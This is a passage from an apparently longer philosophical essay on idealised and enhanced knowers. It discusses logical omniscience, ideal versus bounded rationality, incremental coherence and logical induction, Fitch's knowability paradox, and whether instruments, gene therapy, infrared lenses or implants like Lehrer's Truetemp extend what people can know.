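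In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience*, Bjerring shows why the possible-worlds model of knowledge makes agents logically omniscient. A logical truth holds in every possible world, including every world the agent has not ruled out, so the agent knows it. If A logically entails B, then B is true in every world where A is true, so anyone who knows A also knows B. In this model, a great mathematician and a child who has just learned the axioms of arithmetic know the same theorems. Agents can differ only in which worlds their evidence has ruled out, so the model cannot represent an improvement in reasoning.

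Robert Stalnaker defended the model by redescribing the apparent failures. On his view, a person who seems not to know a logical truth may instead not know which proposition a sentence expresses, or may hold the relevant beliefs in separate compartments and fail to put them together. The first explanation does not fit a student who knows what every symbol in a formula means, and how the symbols combine, but has not worked out whether the formula is a theorem.

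Hintikka later allowed "impossible possible worlds", which look possible to the agent but contain a hidden contradiction. An agent that has not ruled out such a world can fail to know a theorem. But if any set of sentences may count as a world, the agent can also fail to know that it is either raining or not raining. We want a model of a person who makes simple inferences reliably but misses difficult ones. Such a model seems to require worlds with subtle contradictions but no blatant ones.

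Bjerring proves that there are no such worlds if each world has to be complete, meaning that it contains every sentence or its negation. He counts a contradiction as blatant if a single step of reasoning brings it into the open. Take a plumber who believes four things:

- The pump is on.
- The valve is open.
- If the pump is on, then if the valve is open, water is flowing.
- No water is flowing.

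These four beliefs are inconsistent, but it takes two steps to see this, so a tired plumber might miss it. A complete world containing all four must also contain either "if the valve is open, water is flowing" or its negation, and either one makes the contradiction blatant. The conditional contradicts the beliefs that the valve is open and that no water is flowing in one step. Its negation takes one step to contradict the third belief together with the belief that the pump is on.

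The same thing happens with arguments of any length. A long proof is a chain of short steps, and a complete world settles every sentence along the chain, so a world where the premises are true and the conclusion is false must violate at least one of those steps. Anyone who uses complete worlds must therefore choose between modelling agents that know all of logic and agents that may fail at the simplest inference. Bjerring leaves open the option of using incomplete worlds, but that would require specifying which sentences a world may leave undecided.

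### Whether an unreachable ideal is worth studying

People cannot be logically omniscient, and many philosophers hold that nobody ought to do what they cannot do. Christensen replies that we call a man with paranoid delusions irrational without implying that he could do better. He thinks we ordinarily judge people's rationality by how close they come to ideals they cannot reach, such as complete freedom from wishful thinking. Engineers likewise know what it means to bring a car closer to perfect efficiency, even though no car can reach it.

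Carr compares the norms of rationality to the rules of a library. You ought to return your books on time, but if you return them late, you ought to pay the fine. Similarly, you ought never to forget evidence, but if you have forgotten some, your credences ought to fit what you remember. On this account, ideal and ordinary norms are based on the same ranking of states of mind from better to worse, but differ in which human limits they take as given.

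Carr's main argument for studying the top of the ranking is that only the top is "normatively robust", meaning that it depends on neither convention nor context. Ordinary standards excuse forgetting but not overrating one's own driving, although both are nearly universal and people can improve on both. She doubts that there is any privileged place to draw the line between what is excused and what is not.

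Carr also discusses an imaginary reasoner, Fictional Lagrange, who infers directly from the axioms of arithmetic that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, yet most people would call it irrational to believe the theorem on that basis. Carr's explanation, which draws on work by Sinan Dogramaci, is that people need a short list of shared rules to trust one another's conclusions, though a different list would have worked equally well. An ideal agent can use every valid rule and does not need a list. If this is right, an enhanced mind that could see directly that the theorem follows from the axioms would reason better than we do, even though it would break our rules of good reasoning.

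Thorstad defends the study of bounded rationality, which asks how agents should think given their limits. Walking from Oxford to London may be irrational when there is a train, even for someone able to do it, and long calculations can be irrational for the same reason. Simple rules of thumb sometimes give more accurate answers with less effort, because complicated rules can end up fitted to chance patterns in the data. Against Carr, he points out that this approach doesn't require conventions, since limited agents can be ranked by their accuracy, their coherence or the value of the results. That seems to me to answer the objection about the ranking, though one must still specify which limits to hold fixed. This is less of a problem than it looks for comparisons between agents, because the question being asked should already specify their architecture and resources.

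*Robustness and the Distinctive Properties of Epistemic Ideals* (2026) criticises Carr's view by her own standard of robustness. It argues that anyone who wants robust norms must confirm that the central results of idealised epistemology also hold in other contexts, and that understanding the fundamental nature of epistemic norms requires frameworks from non-ideal epistemology. Carr could answer that she means something different by "robust", because a norm can be free of convention even if it holds only for perfect agents. But such a norm would not guide anyone else, just as Good's theorem did not guide the agent with the needle.

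In *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory in Epistemology*, McKenna and Dunne make a more political criticism, adapted from Charles Mills's attack on ideal theories of justice. They object that theories which leave out human psychology, oppressive institutions and misleading surroundings cannot explain the ignorance these produce, and may also give bad advice. An ideal reasoner loses nothing by hearing every argument, for example, but a person surrounded by skilled propaganda might. They report Mona Simion's reply that epistemologists should study how people ought to form beliefs and leave the rest to psychologists and sociologists, whose findings still matter because "ought" implies "can". That last point concedes much to the critics, since it means that people have no obligation to be logically omniscient.

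### When an ideal agent has reason to doubt itself

Skipper, in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic*, denies what all these critics accept, that a perfect reasoner would know all of logic. Suppose Dr Smart, a brilliant logician, writes a flawless proof of a logical truth, L, then learns that someone had slipped her a drug that probably impaired her reasoning while she wrote it. If she were an ordinary logician, remaining certain of L would be dogmatic, since she has no independent reason to think she is immune to the drug. Now suppose she never makes mistakes in logic. Her evidence that she was impaired is misleading but just as strong, so remaining certain still looks dogmatic.

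Christensen shows how such doubts conflict with coherence. Let T be a theorem that I have proved, and let M be the claim that a mistake has led me to believe T falsely. M entails that T is false, so if I give M a credence of 0.01, my credence in T can be at most 0.99. But because T is a theorem, the laws of probability require my credence in it to be 1. To be coherent, I would have to give M a credence of 0, even if someone told me that my coffee had been drugged. Christensen concludes that for agents with limited information, the ideals of respecting logic and respecting evidence about oneself can conflict.

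Smithies resists this. He thinks logic always gives everyone the strongest possible reason to believe a logical truth, and that evidence of impairment only prevents ordinary people from using that reason. A perfect logician would think, "My proof is probably flawed, but L is certainly true." Skipper objects that if people have a reason to believe something, they must be able, at least in principle, to believe it properly on the basis of that reason. On Smithies's view, ordinary people who have learned about the drug have a reason they cannot use even in principle.

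Skipper's side seems stronger to me. Nobody could tell from Dr Smart's stated position whether she was a perfect logician or an ordinary one who had taken the drug. Stipulating that the ideal agent also knows how well its own reasoning works would remove its doubts, but how reliable its reasoning is is an empirical matter, and the ideal was supposed to leave the agent's empirical knowledge limited.

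### Steps towards coherence that make things worse

Even where the ideal is clear, an agent who corrects one fault and leaves another can end up less accurate. Suppose a detective knows that exactly one of three suspects, Ann, Bob and Cy, is guilty. Her credence in the guilt of each is 1/3, and her credence that the guilty one is "Ann or Bob" is 0.9, as it is for "Bob or Cy" and "Ann or Cy".

The detective's credences have two faults. Each paired credence should equal the sum of two single ones, which is 2/3, but it is higher. The paired credences should also add up to 2 instead of 2.7, because exactly two of the three paired claims are true. She notices only the first fault and repairs it by raising each single credence to 0.45. Each pair now adds up correctly, but her paired credences are still too high, and her single credences now are too, since they add up to 1.35 instead of 1. The table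 gives the total Brier penalty over all six claims, which is the same whoever is guilty.

| Credences | Each suspect | Each pair | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.33 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| After the bad repair | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.54 |
| Part of the way to coherence | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1.39 |
| Fully coherent | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The bad repair makes the detective's credences less accurate whoever the culprit is. The last two rows follow a method that Julia Staffel recommends in *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) and that Konek examines in *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*. The agent finds the coherent credences closest to her own, using a measure of distance that matches the scoring rule, and moves all her credences in a straight line towards them. For the Brier rule, the distance is the sum of the squared differences. Every step along this line increases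 accuracy whatever the facts turn out to be. The detective's bad repair satisfied three more rules of probability but took her further from the nearest coherent credences, so counting broken rules is a poor way to measure progress.

Staffel's route also reduces an agent's exposure to a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent considers fair but that together guarantee a loss. Someone with a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails will sell two tickets for 0.2 each, one that pays 1 on heads and one that pays 1 on tails. He takes in 0.4 and must pay out 1, so he is certain to lose 0.6. If he raises both credences to 0.4, the loss drops to 0.2, and at 0.5 it disappears.

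Konek's main example shows that a guaranteed gain is not always the best one available. Joshua has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails, and he knows that the coin lands heads one time in five. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5, and moving to them reduces his Brier penalty from 0.68 to 0.50 however the coin lands. But if he left heads at 0.2 and raised tails to 0.8, his expected penalty would be only 0.32. His penalty would be 1.28 if the coin landed heads, but he has good evidence that it probably won't.

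The guaranteed route can even make Joshua choose worse. Suppose he must choose between one option that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and another that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. If he acts on his credence of 0.2 in heads, he takes the second option, which is worth 4.6 on average. If he has raised that credence to 0.5, he takes the first, which is worth 3.8. Staffel doesn't offer the direct route as general advice, and it makes most sense for someone with no evidence about which of their credences is at fault.

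According to *Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (2021), Bayesian updating can also make an incoherent agent more incoherent, depending on what it happens to observe. Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.25 that her alarm will ring, 0.1 that it will ring and there will be a fire, and 0.1 that it will ring and there will be no fire. The last two credences should add up to the first, but they fall short by 0.05. This mistake might never matter if the alarm doesn't ring. If it does ring, she divides each of the two by 0.25 and gets 0.4 for a fire and 0.4 for no fire, which fall short of 1 by 0.2.

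How much people should care about coherence in practice is unclear. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, maintain that there is little evidence that violations harm people or, where they do, that people fail to learn to avoid them. *Accuracy and Coherence* adds that, past a certain point, changes in thinking that make people's judgements more accurate often also make them less coherent. This is compatible with Staffel's result, which is only that some more coherent credences would be more accurate still. Finding those credences may be harder than solving the original problem.

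### Logical induction

A reasoner can also start out ignorant of most of logic and approach the ideal over time. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes a computer program that does this. Each day the program assigns credences to mathematical sentences, while a separate process slowly lists the theorems it has proved so far.

The test of the program's credences works like a market. A share in a sentence pays 1 if the sentence is true, and the program's credence is the price at which it will buy or sell. Imaginary traders bet against the program using strategies that a computer can carry out reasonably quickly. A trader exploits the program if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. We calculate these gains and losses under every assignment of true and false to the sentences that is consistent, by propositional logic alone,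 with the theorems listed so far. The program satisfies the logical induction criterion if no such trader exploits it.

Suppose the program priced a conjecture and its negation at 0.4 each forever. A trader could buy one share of each every day for a total of 0.8 and be sure of getting back 1, so its profits would grow without limit. The program can satisfy the criterion only if the two prices add up to 1 in the long run. The traders are like people looking for Dutch books, except that they also profit from mathematical patterns the program has missed.

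Garrabrant and colleagues prove that any program satisfying the criterion has several attractive properties:

- Its credence in each sentence settles down to a limit, and the limits are coherent.
- If a fast method can generate a series of theorems, one for each day, the program's credence in each day's theorem approaches 1, even if the proofs are too long for anyone to have found them by then.
- If no fast method can predict the distant digits of π better than chance, its credence that a particular distant digit is a 7 approaches one in ten.

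They also show that such a program exists, by describing one. It simulates a growing list of traders and searches each day for prices at which they can gain almost nothing. The calculation required grows so quickly that nobody could use the program on a serious problem.

A deeper limitation is that all the guarantees concern the long run. A program could give absurd credences for its first million days and still satisfy the criterion if it behaved well afterwards. Staffel's route, by contrast, guarantees a gain at every step but assumes that the agent can find the nearest coherent credences. The program's progress is an extension because it needs only more time. But the program never becomes logically omniscient, and there are mathematical questions that no program can settle, however long it runs.

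### Why nobody could know every truth unless somebody already does

Suppose we also removed the limit on evidence and defined an ideal knower as one that could know any truth. Many philosophers have found it natural to think that every truth could in principle be known. In 1963 the American logician Frederic Fitch published an argument, which he credited to an anonymous referee, that if every truth could be known, then every truth is known. This makes the view harder to believe than it looks.

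Suppose that the number of leaves on a certain tree at noon yesterday was even, and that nobody ever knows this because nobody counted and the leaves have since blown away. Let p be the claim that the number was even, and let q be the claim that p is true and nobody ever knows that p. Then q is also true, but the argument shows that nobody could know it.

1. Suppose that somebody knew q.
2. Anyone who knows that two things are both true knows each of them. So this person would know p, and would also know that nobody ever knows p.
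3. Whatever anyone knows is true. So it would be true that nobody ever knows p.
4. But by step 2 this person does know p, which is a contradiction. So it is impossible for anyone to know q.
5. If every truth could be known, q could not be true, since we have just shown that nobody could know it.
6. So there would be no truth that nobody ever knows. In other words, somebody would know every truth at some time.

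The argument assumes almost nothing about knowledge, and improving the knower doesn't avoid its conclusion. An agent with perfect eyesight and unlimited memory could have counted the leaves, but then q would have been false, so the agent could not have known it. Carr makes a related point about belief. If you are uncertain of a truth, it is also true that you are uncertain of it, but you cannot become certain of both and be right about both.

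The result rules out a world in which some truths remain unknown but each could be known by some possible knower. It does not rule out an omniscient being. If one exists, it knows p, and q is false. We therefore cannot define an ideal knower as an agent that could know everything that is true as things stand, because its knowledge would make some of those truths false.

The main reply I will consider is Neil Tennant's, which restricts the principle. In *The Taming of the True* (1997), he proposes that a truth can be known if supposing that somebody knows it involves no contradiction. The number of leaves passes this test, but q fails it. Critics complain that this merely exempts the counterexamples. The complaint has some force against philosophers who hold that truth consists in being knowable, because they need to explain why q is true at all. It has much less force if the aim is to compare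 knowers. When we ask whether one agent could know more about the tree than another, we are asking about the leaves, and we can leave out claims that are true only because nobody has found them out.

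## New evidence from instruments and added senses

Nobody counted the leaves on the tree, but a good photograph taken at noon would have shown whether their number was even. People have learned a great deal by using devices to register things they would otherwise have missed.

### From the world to a belief

Suppose a woman looks at a tomato and comes to believe it is red. Light from the tomato enters her eye, receptor cells at the back of the eye absorb some of it, and nerve cells compare the receptors' responses. Her belief also draws on what she knows about tomatoes and lighting. Any part of this process can be improved. A magnifying glass changes the light before it reaches the eye, gene therapy can change the receptors, and practice may sharpen the comparison. A course in radiology changes only what a doctor concludes from the grey patches on an X-ray.

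Most people have three types of cones, the receptors for colour. They are called L, M and S because they respond best to long, middle and short wavelengths. A single cone cannot distinguish a change in wavelength from a change in brightness, a limitation that *It's not easy seeing green* describes as the principle of univariance. Suppose a cone absorbs 60% of light A and 30% of light B. It absorbs 60 units from either 100 units of A or 200 units of B, so it responds identically to both. A cone of another type, which absorbs 20% of A and 40% of B, would absorb 20 units from the same amount of A and 80 from the same amount of B. The brain can distinguish the lights by comparing the responses of the two types. According to *Spatial summation of individual cones in human color vision*, it then infers which light most probably produced the pattern of activity.

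Later processing cannot restore a difference that the receptors have lost. An eye with only the first type of cone would send the brain the same signal for both lights, and no amount of thinking about that signal would reveal the difference between them.

A change earlier in the chain can still help. If a person with this eye holds up a filter that passes half of light A and all of light B, the cone's response to A falls from 60 to 30 while its response to B stays at 60. The filter substitutes for a second type of cone, provided that the person can look once with it and once without it, and remember the first look.

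### Extrapolation, conversion and augmentation

In *Extending Ourselves* (2004), the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys distinguishes three ways of adding to the senses. Extrapolation carries an existing sense further, as a telescope does for sight. Conversion turns a signal into a form that people can sense, as when a ship's sonar display turns echoes into a picture. Augmentation detects features of the world that no human sense detects, as a compass does with the earth's magnetic field. The categories overlap, because a compass also converts what it detects into a needle position that a sailor can see.

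A sailor uses a compass through ordinary sight and learning, so the compass is a resource and the answers he gets from it are an extension, even though augmentation sounds the most likely of the three to give new access. The same is true of the telescope and the sonar display. Humphreys classifies devices by what they detect, whereas the difference between extension and new access depends on what would have to change in the agent.

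New experiences are harder to classify. In *Reinventing Ourselves*, Clark describes devices that Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built for blind people in the 1960s and 1970s. A camera on the wearer's head controlled a grid of blunt pins that pressed on the back. At first, wearers felt only a vague tingling. After wearing the grid during everyday activities such as walking and eating, they reported rough, quasi-visual experiences of looming objects, and ducked when someone threw a ball at their heads. Some could bat a ball as it rolled off a table.

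Wearers' control of the camera seems to have been crucial, since it let them find out how their own movements changed the signal. Once trained, they could switch to a hand-held camera or move the grid to another patch of skin without losing acuity. Scratching an itch under the grid had no "visual" effect.

Clark asks whether such a person is the same user with a new tool or a new, extended agent. He prefers the second description when the brain reorganises itself around the device. His evidence includes an experiment in which a monkey with electrodes in its brain moved a cursor by neural activity alone. When the experimenters added a robot arm to the loop, with a delay of 60 to 90 milliseconds, the monkey's performance dropped sharply and took two days to recover. They also found lasting changes in how some of its neurons responded.

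This evidence does not settle where the agent ends, because learning to ride a bicycle presumably changes neurons too. On the convention adopted earlier, the grid is a resource because it works through the skin and the ordinary capacity to learn. If its wearers had a new kind of experience, a resource was enough to produce it. Their reports are some evidence that they did, but their ducking is much weaker evidence, because a person who felt only pressure on her back could also duck once she had learned what the pressure meant.

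Humphreys concludes that human abilities are no longer the ultimate standard of correctness in epistemology. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) discusses what he calls the hybrid scenario, in which people and machines work together and the relevant outputs have to be translated into terms that fit a human scientific perspective. In that scenario, the detector can be as unlike a human sense as one likes, but the chain still ends with a human belief. (Whether that belief counts as knowledge is a further question.)

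### Whether a microscope user observes microbes

All this assumes that instruments reveal things in the world. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen is more cautious. His constructive empiricism holds that science aims only at theories that are right about everything observable, and that scientists who accept a theory need not believe the rest of what it says. He counts something as observable only if human beings could observe it with their unaided senses. Jupiter's moons qualify because a person who travelled close enough would see them, but microbes do not, because nobody could see one with the naked eye from any distance.

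Toon's *Empiricism for cyborgs* (2014) explains that van Fraassen treats a microscope as a machine that produces images, which are new things to look at. He compares these images to rainbows, which he calls public hallucinations because everyone can point to a rainbow and photograph it, although there is no coloured arch in the field. Van Fraassen suspends judgement about whether microbes exist.

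One dispute is whether scientists should believe only what their theories say about observable things, and a separate one is whether instruments make more things observable. Someone could accept van Fraassen's restriction on belief and still say that people observe microbes through microscopes.

In 1962, Grover Maxwell imagined a human mutant who could observe ultraviolet light or X-rays as other people observe visible light. He concluded that nothing is unobservable in principle, since anything could be observed by a creature with suitable organs. Van Fraassen replied that "observable" means observable to us, and that the mutant's abilities don't show what we can see with our own eyes.

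Paul Churchland's 1985 example is harder to dismiss. He imagines humanoids who are born with a living electron microscope over the left eye. It projects its image onto a retina like ours, and the rest of their nervous system is also like ours. They can observe virus particles, so on van Fraassen's view they may believe in viruses. Suppose a human being straps an equivalent microscope over his own left eye and has exactly the same experience. Van Fraassen apparently has to tell the human to withhold the belief that the humanoids are allowed. Churchland thinks this is a double standard.

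Van Fraassen answers that the example conflates two situations. If we accept the humanoids as persons and members of our epistemic community, then "us" includes them, and viruses have become observable to us. If we do not, we cannot assume that they are in contact with viruses without begging the question. This reply avoids the charge of inconsistency, but it implies that viruses could become observable through a decision about membership, without any change in the viruses or in any human eye. What a biologist may believe when she looks into a microscope would then depend on whom her community had admitted.

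Drawing on laboratory practice, Ian Hacking points out that electron and fluorescence microscopes often produce the same pattern from the same specimen, even though they rely on different physical processes. He thinks it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if the pattern were an artefact of both processes. Toon notes that this looks like an inference to the best explanation, a form of argument that van Fraassen rejects, although Hacking denied relying on it.

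We can restate Hacking's point in terms of credences. Suppose the two microscopes would agree nine times in ten if the structure were real, and one time in a hundred if each were producing its own artefact. Agreement then multiplies the odds in favour of a real structure by 90. This is strong evidence against such artefacts. But it cannot count against van Fraassen's alternative, that everything observable will go on exactly as if there were cells, because that hypothesis also predicts matching images.

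Toon instead uses a principle from Clark and Chalmers. If a process would count as part of someone's thinking or perceiving when it happened inside the head, it should also count when it happens outside. Toon asks us to imagine a Martian whose head contains a mechanism equivalent to a human eye plus a light microscope. He argues that we would readily say the Martian perceives microbes, and that a scientist using a microscope perceives them too, since her case differs only in that the microscope is outside her skull. Churchland asked why it should matter whether a microscope is part of the perceiver. Toon replies to van Fraassen that the microscope is already part of the perceiver, and that our community has long included such perceivers.

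Several objections concern differences between microscopes and eyes. For example, light microscopes combine diffracted rays in a way that ordinary vision does not. Toon replies that the Martian need not perceive microbes the way we see tomatoes. Clark and Chalmers also suggested that an outside device must be constantly available and automatically trusted to count as part of the mind, whereas scientists go home at night and sometimes suspect their equipment. Toon then imagines that the Martian's mechanism works only when he has had a good meal and that he occasionally distrusts it, yet he still seems to perceive microbes when he uses it. Toon admits that dropping the conditions might let too many things count as parts of the mind.

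Van Fraassen's best reply is probably that our community includes people who use microscopes but has never admitted a person who is partly made of them. Toon accepts that the outcome may depend on what a person is.

This disagreement matters less for comparing knowers than one might expect. All sides can agree that a biologist with a microscope is much better at predicting which images will appear than a biologist without one. On van Fraassen's view, she has learned to answer questions only about images. On the usual realist view, she can also answer questions about microbes, and her gain is an extension. If Toon is right, the gain may count as new access, as it did for the clerk with his notebook.

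### Locke's warning

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke considers whether sharper senses would be an advantage. He imagines a man with "microscopical eyes", whose sight is thousands of times more acute than the best microscope of the day. The man might discover the texture and motion of the tiny parts of bodies, but he would live in a different world from everyone else. He might see the particles in a clock's spring but be unable to tell the time, because he could not take in the hands and the dial together. Locke doubts that he could find his way to the market. Locke also thinks that hearing a thousand times more acute would be a constant distraction, and would make it harder to sleep or think in the quietest retreat than it now is in the middle of a sea battle.

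The clock and the noise illustrate different dangers. The man with the clock has lost information, because he can now resolve the particles but can no longer read the dial. Ordinary eyes can read the dial but not resolve the particles, so Blackwell's order ranks neither pair of eyes above the other. The person with acute hearing may have lost no information, but takes in more than a human mind can ignore, so Good's case for free evidence does not apply.

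Both dangers are smaller for someone who can choose when to use the new sense. A biologist can look up from her microscope, and Churchland's humanoids have a microscope over only one eye. Locke conjectured that angels might be able to reshape their sense organs to suit whatever they were doing, which would give them an advantage over us.

### Monkeys with a third type of cone

Enhancement can improve an agent's discrimination, its ability to tell things apart, and can also change how things look to the agent. Experimenters can measure discrimination from the choices an animal or person makes. How things look to the agent is harder to study, particularly in subjects that cannot talk.

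Male squirrel monkeys have only two types of cone and are red–green colour-blind, while some females have three. In *Gene therapy for red–green colour blindness in adult primates*, Mancuso, Hauswirth and colleagues (2009) injected a virus carrying the gene for the human L pigment behind the retinas of adult monkeys. In the animals whose colour vision they tested, an estimated 15–36% of the M cones began producing the new pigment, which gave the eye a third type of cone.

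Each monkey had to touch a patch of coloured dots among grey ones on a screen. The dots varied in size and brightness so that the monkeys could not use either to find the patch. The patch could appear in three positions, so a monkey choosing at random would be correct 33% of the time. The experimenters measured how strong a colour had to be for a monkey to choose correctly 57% of the time. They tested two monkeys for more than a year before treatment. Both found blues and yellows easily, with thresholds below 0.03 on a standard colour scale, but always failed with a particular blue-green and a particular red-violet. They did not improve with practice.

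About 20 weeks after the injections, when earlier work had found that the pigment reaches robust levels, both monkeys began to find the two difficult colours. Their average threshold fell to 0.08 and the improvement lasted for more than two years, though a female with three natural types of cone did better, with a threshold below 0.03. Untreated colour-blind monkeys continued to fail. The operation itself was not responsible for the improvement. In an earlier attempt, injections of a less effective virus had produced no reliable change in the eyes' sensitivity, and the one animal whose colour vision the team tested had not improved after a year.

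Mancuso and colleagues checked whether the new pigment had only made the monkeys more sensitive to red light. If so, the monkeys would still have been colour-blind, but a slightly different blue-green would have looked grey to them. The researchers tested the candidate colours and found none that did. The monkeys could also find blue-green dots against a red-violet background. Only two treated animals took these tests, so the results are good evidence that the therapy worked in both, but weak evidence of how often it would work.

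The experiment provides much less evidence about experience. Mancuso and colleagues refer at one point to the monkeys' new "green" and "red" percepts, but they also state that they cannot know whether the animals have new sensations of red and green. To find a patch, a monkey only needs to see some difference between it and its surroundings. The team concluded from the timing that the brain had not needed rewiring, and they suggest that the new signal may have used existing blue-yellow circuits. *Plasticity in perception* treats the role of existing pathways as uncertain and the effect on colour experience as unknown.

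An untreated monkey could perhaps learn to find the patch with a detector that beeped at blue-green, since the monkeys in the experiment learned to work with tones and rewards. For the task of locating the patch, the gain is therefore an extension, even though the treatment changed the monkeys' architecture. A human patient could also describe what had changed. According to *Dyschromatopsia*, however, there is still no effective treatment for red–green colour blindness in people. *Cone Opsins and Inherited Retinal Disease*, a 2026 review, states that gene therapy for inherited colour-vision deficiencies may soon benefit patients.

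### Contact lenses for near-infrared light

Near-infrared light lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. People cannot see it because its photons, the smallest units of light, have too little energy to trigger the pigment in the eye. In 2025, Yuqian Ma, Tian Xue and colleagues in China published an experiment with contact lenses that use nanoparticles to convert near-infrared light into visible light. According to *What we can learn from nature to restore human vision*, nanoparticles of this kind absorb two or more infrared photons and emit one visible photon with more energy.

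*Infrared Contacts Promise Super-Human Vision*, in Optics and Photonics News, reports that volunteers wearing infrared contact lenses recognised both spatial patterns and signals that varied over time, and that the lenses could convert different infrared wavelengths into red, green and blue light. The lenses need no power source. They are transparent, so wearers see ordinary light at the same time, though Nanowerk (2025) reports that infrared vision was better with the eyes closed.

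In Humphreys's terms, the lenses augment human senses by conversion. There is straightforward evidence that wearers gained a new power of discrimination, because infrared signals are invisible without such a device. There is no similar reason to think that they had a new kind of experience. The light that reaches their receptors is ordinary visible light, and a wearer who sees green is presumably seeing the same green as before, in a place where nothing was visible before.

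This can also make colours ambiguous. A green spot may come from a green lamp or an infrared one. Closing the eyes helps the wearer tell them apart because eyelids, like the filter in the earlier example, block visible light more than near-infrared. Someone who did not know how the lenses worked could have more false beliefs about green lamps than before.

The lenses are also weak. According to mivision's *Infrared Contact Lenses Give Super Vision*, they detect only infrared projected from an LED source, and the German broadcaster DW reports that critics consider night-vision devices easier to use and much more powerful. *Multispectral infrared-to-full-color upconversion expanding human vision* (Fu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) later described a more sensitive converter, which turns differences in infrared wavelength and intensity into differences in colour and brightness.

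A more radical approach is to alter the receptors. Pythons and pit vipers sense infrared through heat-sensitive channels in special organs. *Recent advances in photothermal nanomaterials for ophthalmic applications* describes how Nelidova and colleagues used gold rods and heat-sensitive channels to make the surviving receptors of blind mice respond to near-infrared. The signals reached the visual part of the brain and affected the mice's behaviour. Retinal tissue from dead human donors also responded. This is a change of architecture, whereas the lenses are a resource. Like the monkeys, the mice could not describe their experience.

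### A colour outside the natural range

An experiment with human subjects provides direct evidence about experience. M cones respond to wavelengths that L and S cones also respond to, so any natural light that stimulates an M cone also stimulates some neighbouring L or S cones. In *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale* (2025), Fong, Doyle and colleagues tried to stimulate only the M cones. They named the resulting colour "olo".

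The researchers mapped a patch of each subject's retina containing 1,000 to 2,000 cones and identified the type of each cone. Their apparatus then tracked the eye's movements with infrared light and fired about 100,000 tiny laser pulses a second, each at a chosen cone. The subject saw a small square, a little under twice the width of the full moon, slightly to one side of their gaze.

Five people made a total of 222 colour matches by adjusting an ordinary colour until it looked the same as the one from the apparatus. Light of a single wavelength gives the most saturated colours that natural light can produce, but no subject could match olo to any such light without diluting olo with white. The subjects described olo with words such as "teal" and "green, a little blue". They always rated its saturation 4 out of 4, while their ratings for the closest single-wavelength colours averaged 2.9.

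As a control, the experimenters sometimes shifted the pulses two cones away from their targets. The subjects then saw the laser's natural colour. Three of the five subjects had co-written the paper and knew its purpose, but they did not know which condition they were seeing, so expectation is unlikely to explain the difference.

Fong and colleagues estimate that only a third of the light that cones captured went to the intended M cones, so the subjects saw an approximation to pure olo. The matches are good evidence that even this approximation looked different from every colour natural light can produce, but the subjects described it with the names of familiar hues. Colour matching cannot settle whether an unusually intense blue-green is a new kind of experience or an extreme case of an old one. Other researchers had also stimulated M cones selectively by tiring the L cones with red light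 before showing green, though the effect is brief and hard to measure.

When the apparatus drew a red line or a moving red disc on an olo background, the subjects could reliably use the colours to identify the line's orientation or the disc's direction. When the pulses missed their targets, the subjects could only guess. But the experimenters had created these patterns on the subjects' retinas. No surface or lamp in ordinary surroundings looks olo, so seeing it gives a person no new information about those surroundings. The contact lenses, by contrast, give information about infrared light through familiar colours.

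Olo is also an extension, however new the experience is. The laser acts on an unaltered eye from outside, so it is a resource in the same sense as a lamp. Fong and colleagues suggest using the same method to send a red–green colour-blind person's brain the signals it would receive if some cones contained another pigment. They do not know whether the person would see new colours. If the method did produce new colours, the woman with the spectrometer could see the difference between her red and green tiles without any change to her architecture, and her new experience would also be an extension.

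## When an enhancement's output is the agent's own knowledge

Infrared lenses let their wearers see something new, but the wearers still form their own beliefs about it. A more intrusive device could produce the beliefs directly. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined such a device in 1990, and philosophers still disagree about what its owner would know.

### Mr Truetemp

In Lehrer's example of Mr Truetemp, a surgeon implants a thermometer and a small computer in a man's head without telling him. The computer makes him think of whatever temperature a tiny sensor on his scalp records. He thinks about the temperature obsessively and correctly, but he has no idea why and never checks a thermometer. In the version that Sylvan quotes in *On the Autonomy of (Some) Knowledge*, the device also makes him accept these thoughts without reflection.

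A simple reliabilist thinks that knowledge is true belief from a reliable process, so Truetemp knows the temperature. This is less strange than it sounds, because a small child can know that there is milk in her cup without having wondered whether her eyes are reliable. The reliabilist can say that Truetemp has acquired another sense.

Most epistemologists deny that Truetemp knows the temperature. To him, the thought that it is 19 degrees is no better than a hunch, and he would accept it just as readily if the device were broken. Carter (2017), in *Intellectual autonomy, epistemic dependence and cognitive enhancement*, adds that we can hardly give him credit for being right. The child's sight also differs from the implant in how it connects with the rest of her mind. She reaches for things she sees, and finds out that her sight is unreliable in the dark. Truetemp has never tested his thoughts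 about the temperature against anything.

### Knowledge or achievement

On the knowledge account of cognitive enhancement, an intervention enhances a healthy person's mind if it helps them gain knowledge. If Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, his implant fails this test, however many true beliefs it gives him. Carter and Pritchard prefer a rival account, on which the aim of enhancement is cognitive achievement, meaning a success (such as a true belief) that is mainly due to the person's own cognitive ability.

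They explain the idea with an archer. Suppose she shoots well, but a dog catches the arrow in flight and drops it in the bullseye. She has shown skill and the arrow has ended up in the right place, but hitting the target is not her achievement. If the dog jumps and just misses the arrow, the hit is her achievement, even though she nearly failed.

The two accounts can differ in cases involving the same kind of narrow escape. Suppose genetic enhancement has made a detective, Lestrade, much better at seeing how facts explain one another. Given ten facts about a crime scene and a list of three suspects, he quickly works out that Mr X is the murderer. But the police station is full of forged case files, and Lestrade happened to pick up the only genuine one. If knowledge excludes such luck, he doesn't know that Mr X did it, so on this occasion his enhancement has not given him the knowledge it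 was meant to provide. He has still achieved something, because his own reasoning led him from the facts to the murderer.

This weakens the knowledge account less than Carter and Pritchard suggest. The account is about what an intervention helps a person do, and Lestrade's new abilities can still help him gain knowledge even if one choice of file was lucky. They would fail to help only if he spent his whole career among forgeries.

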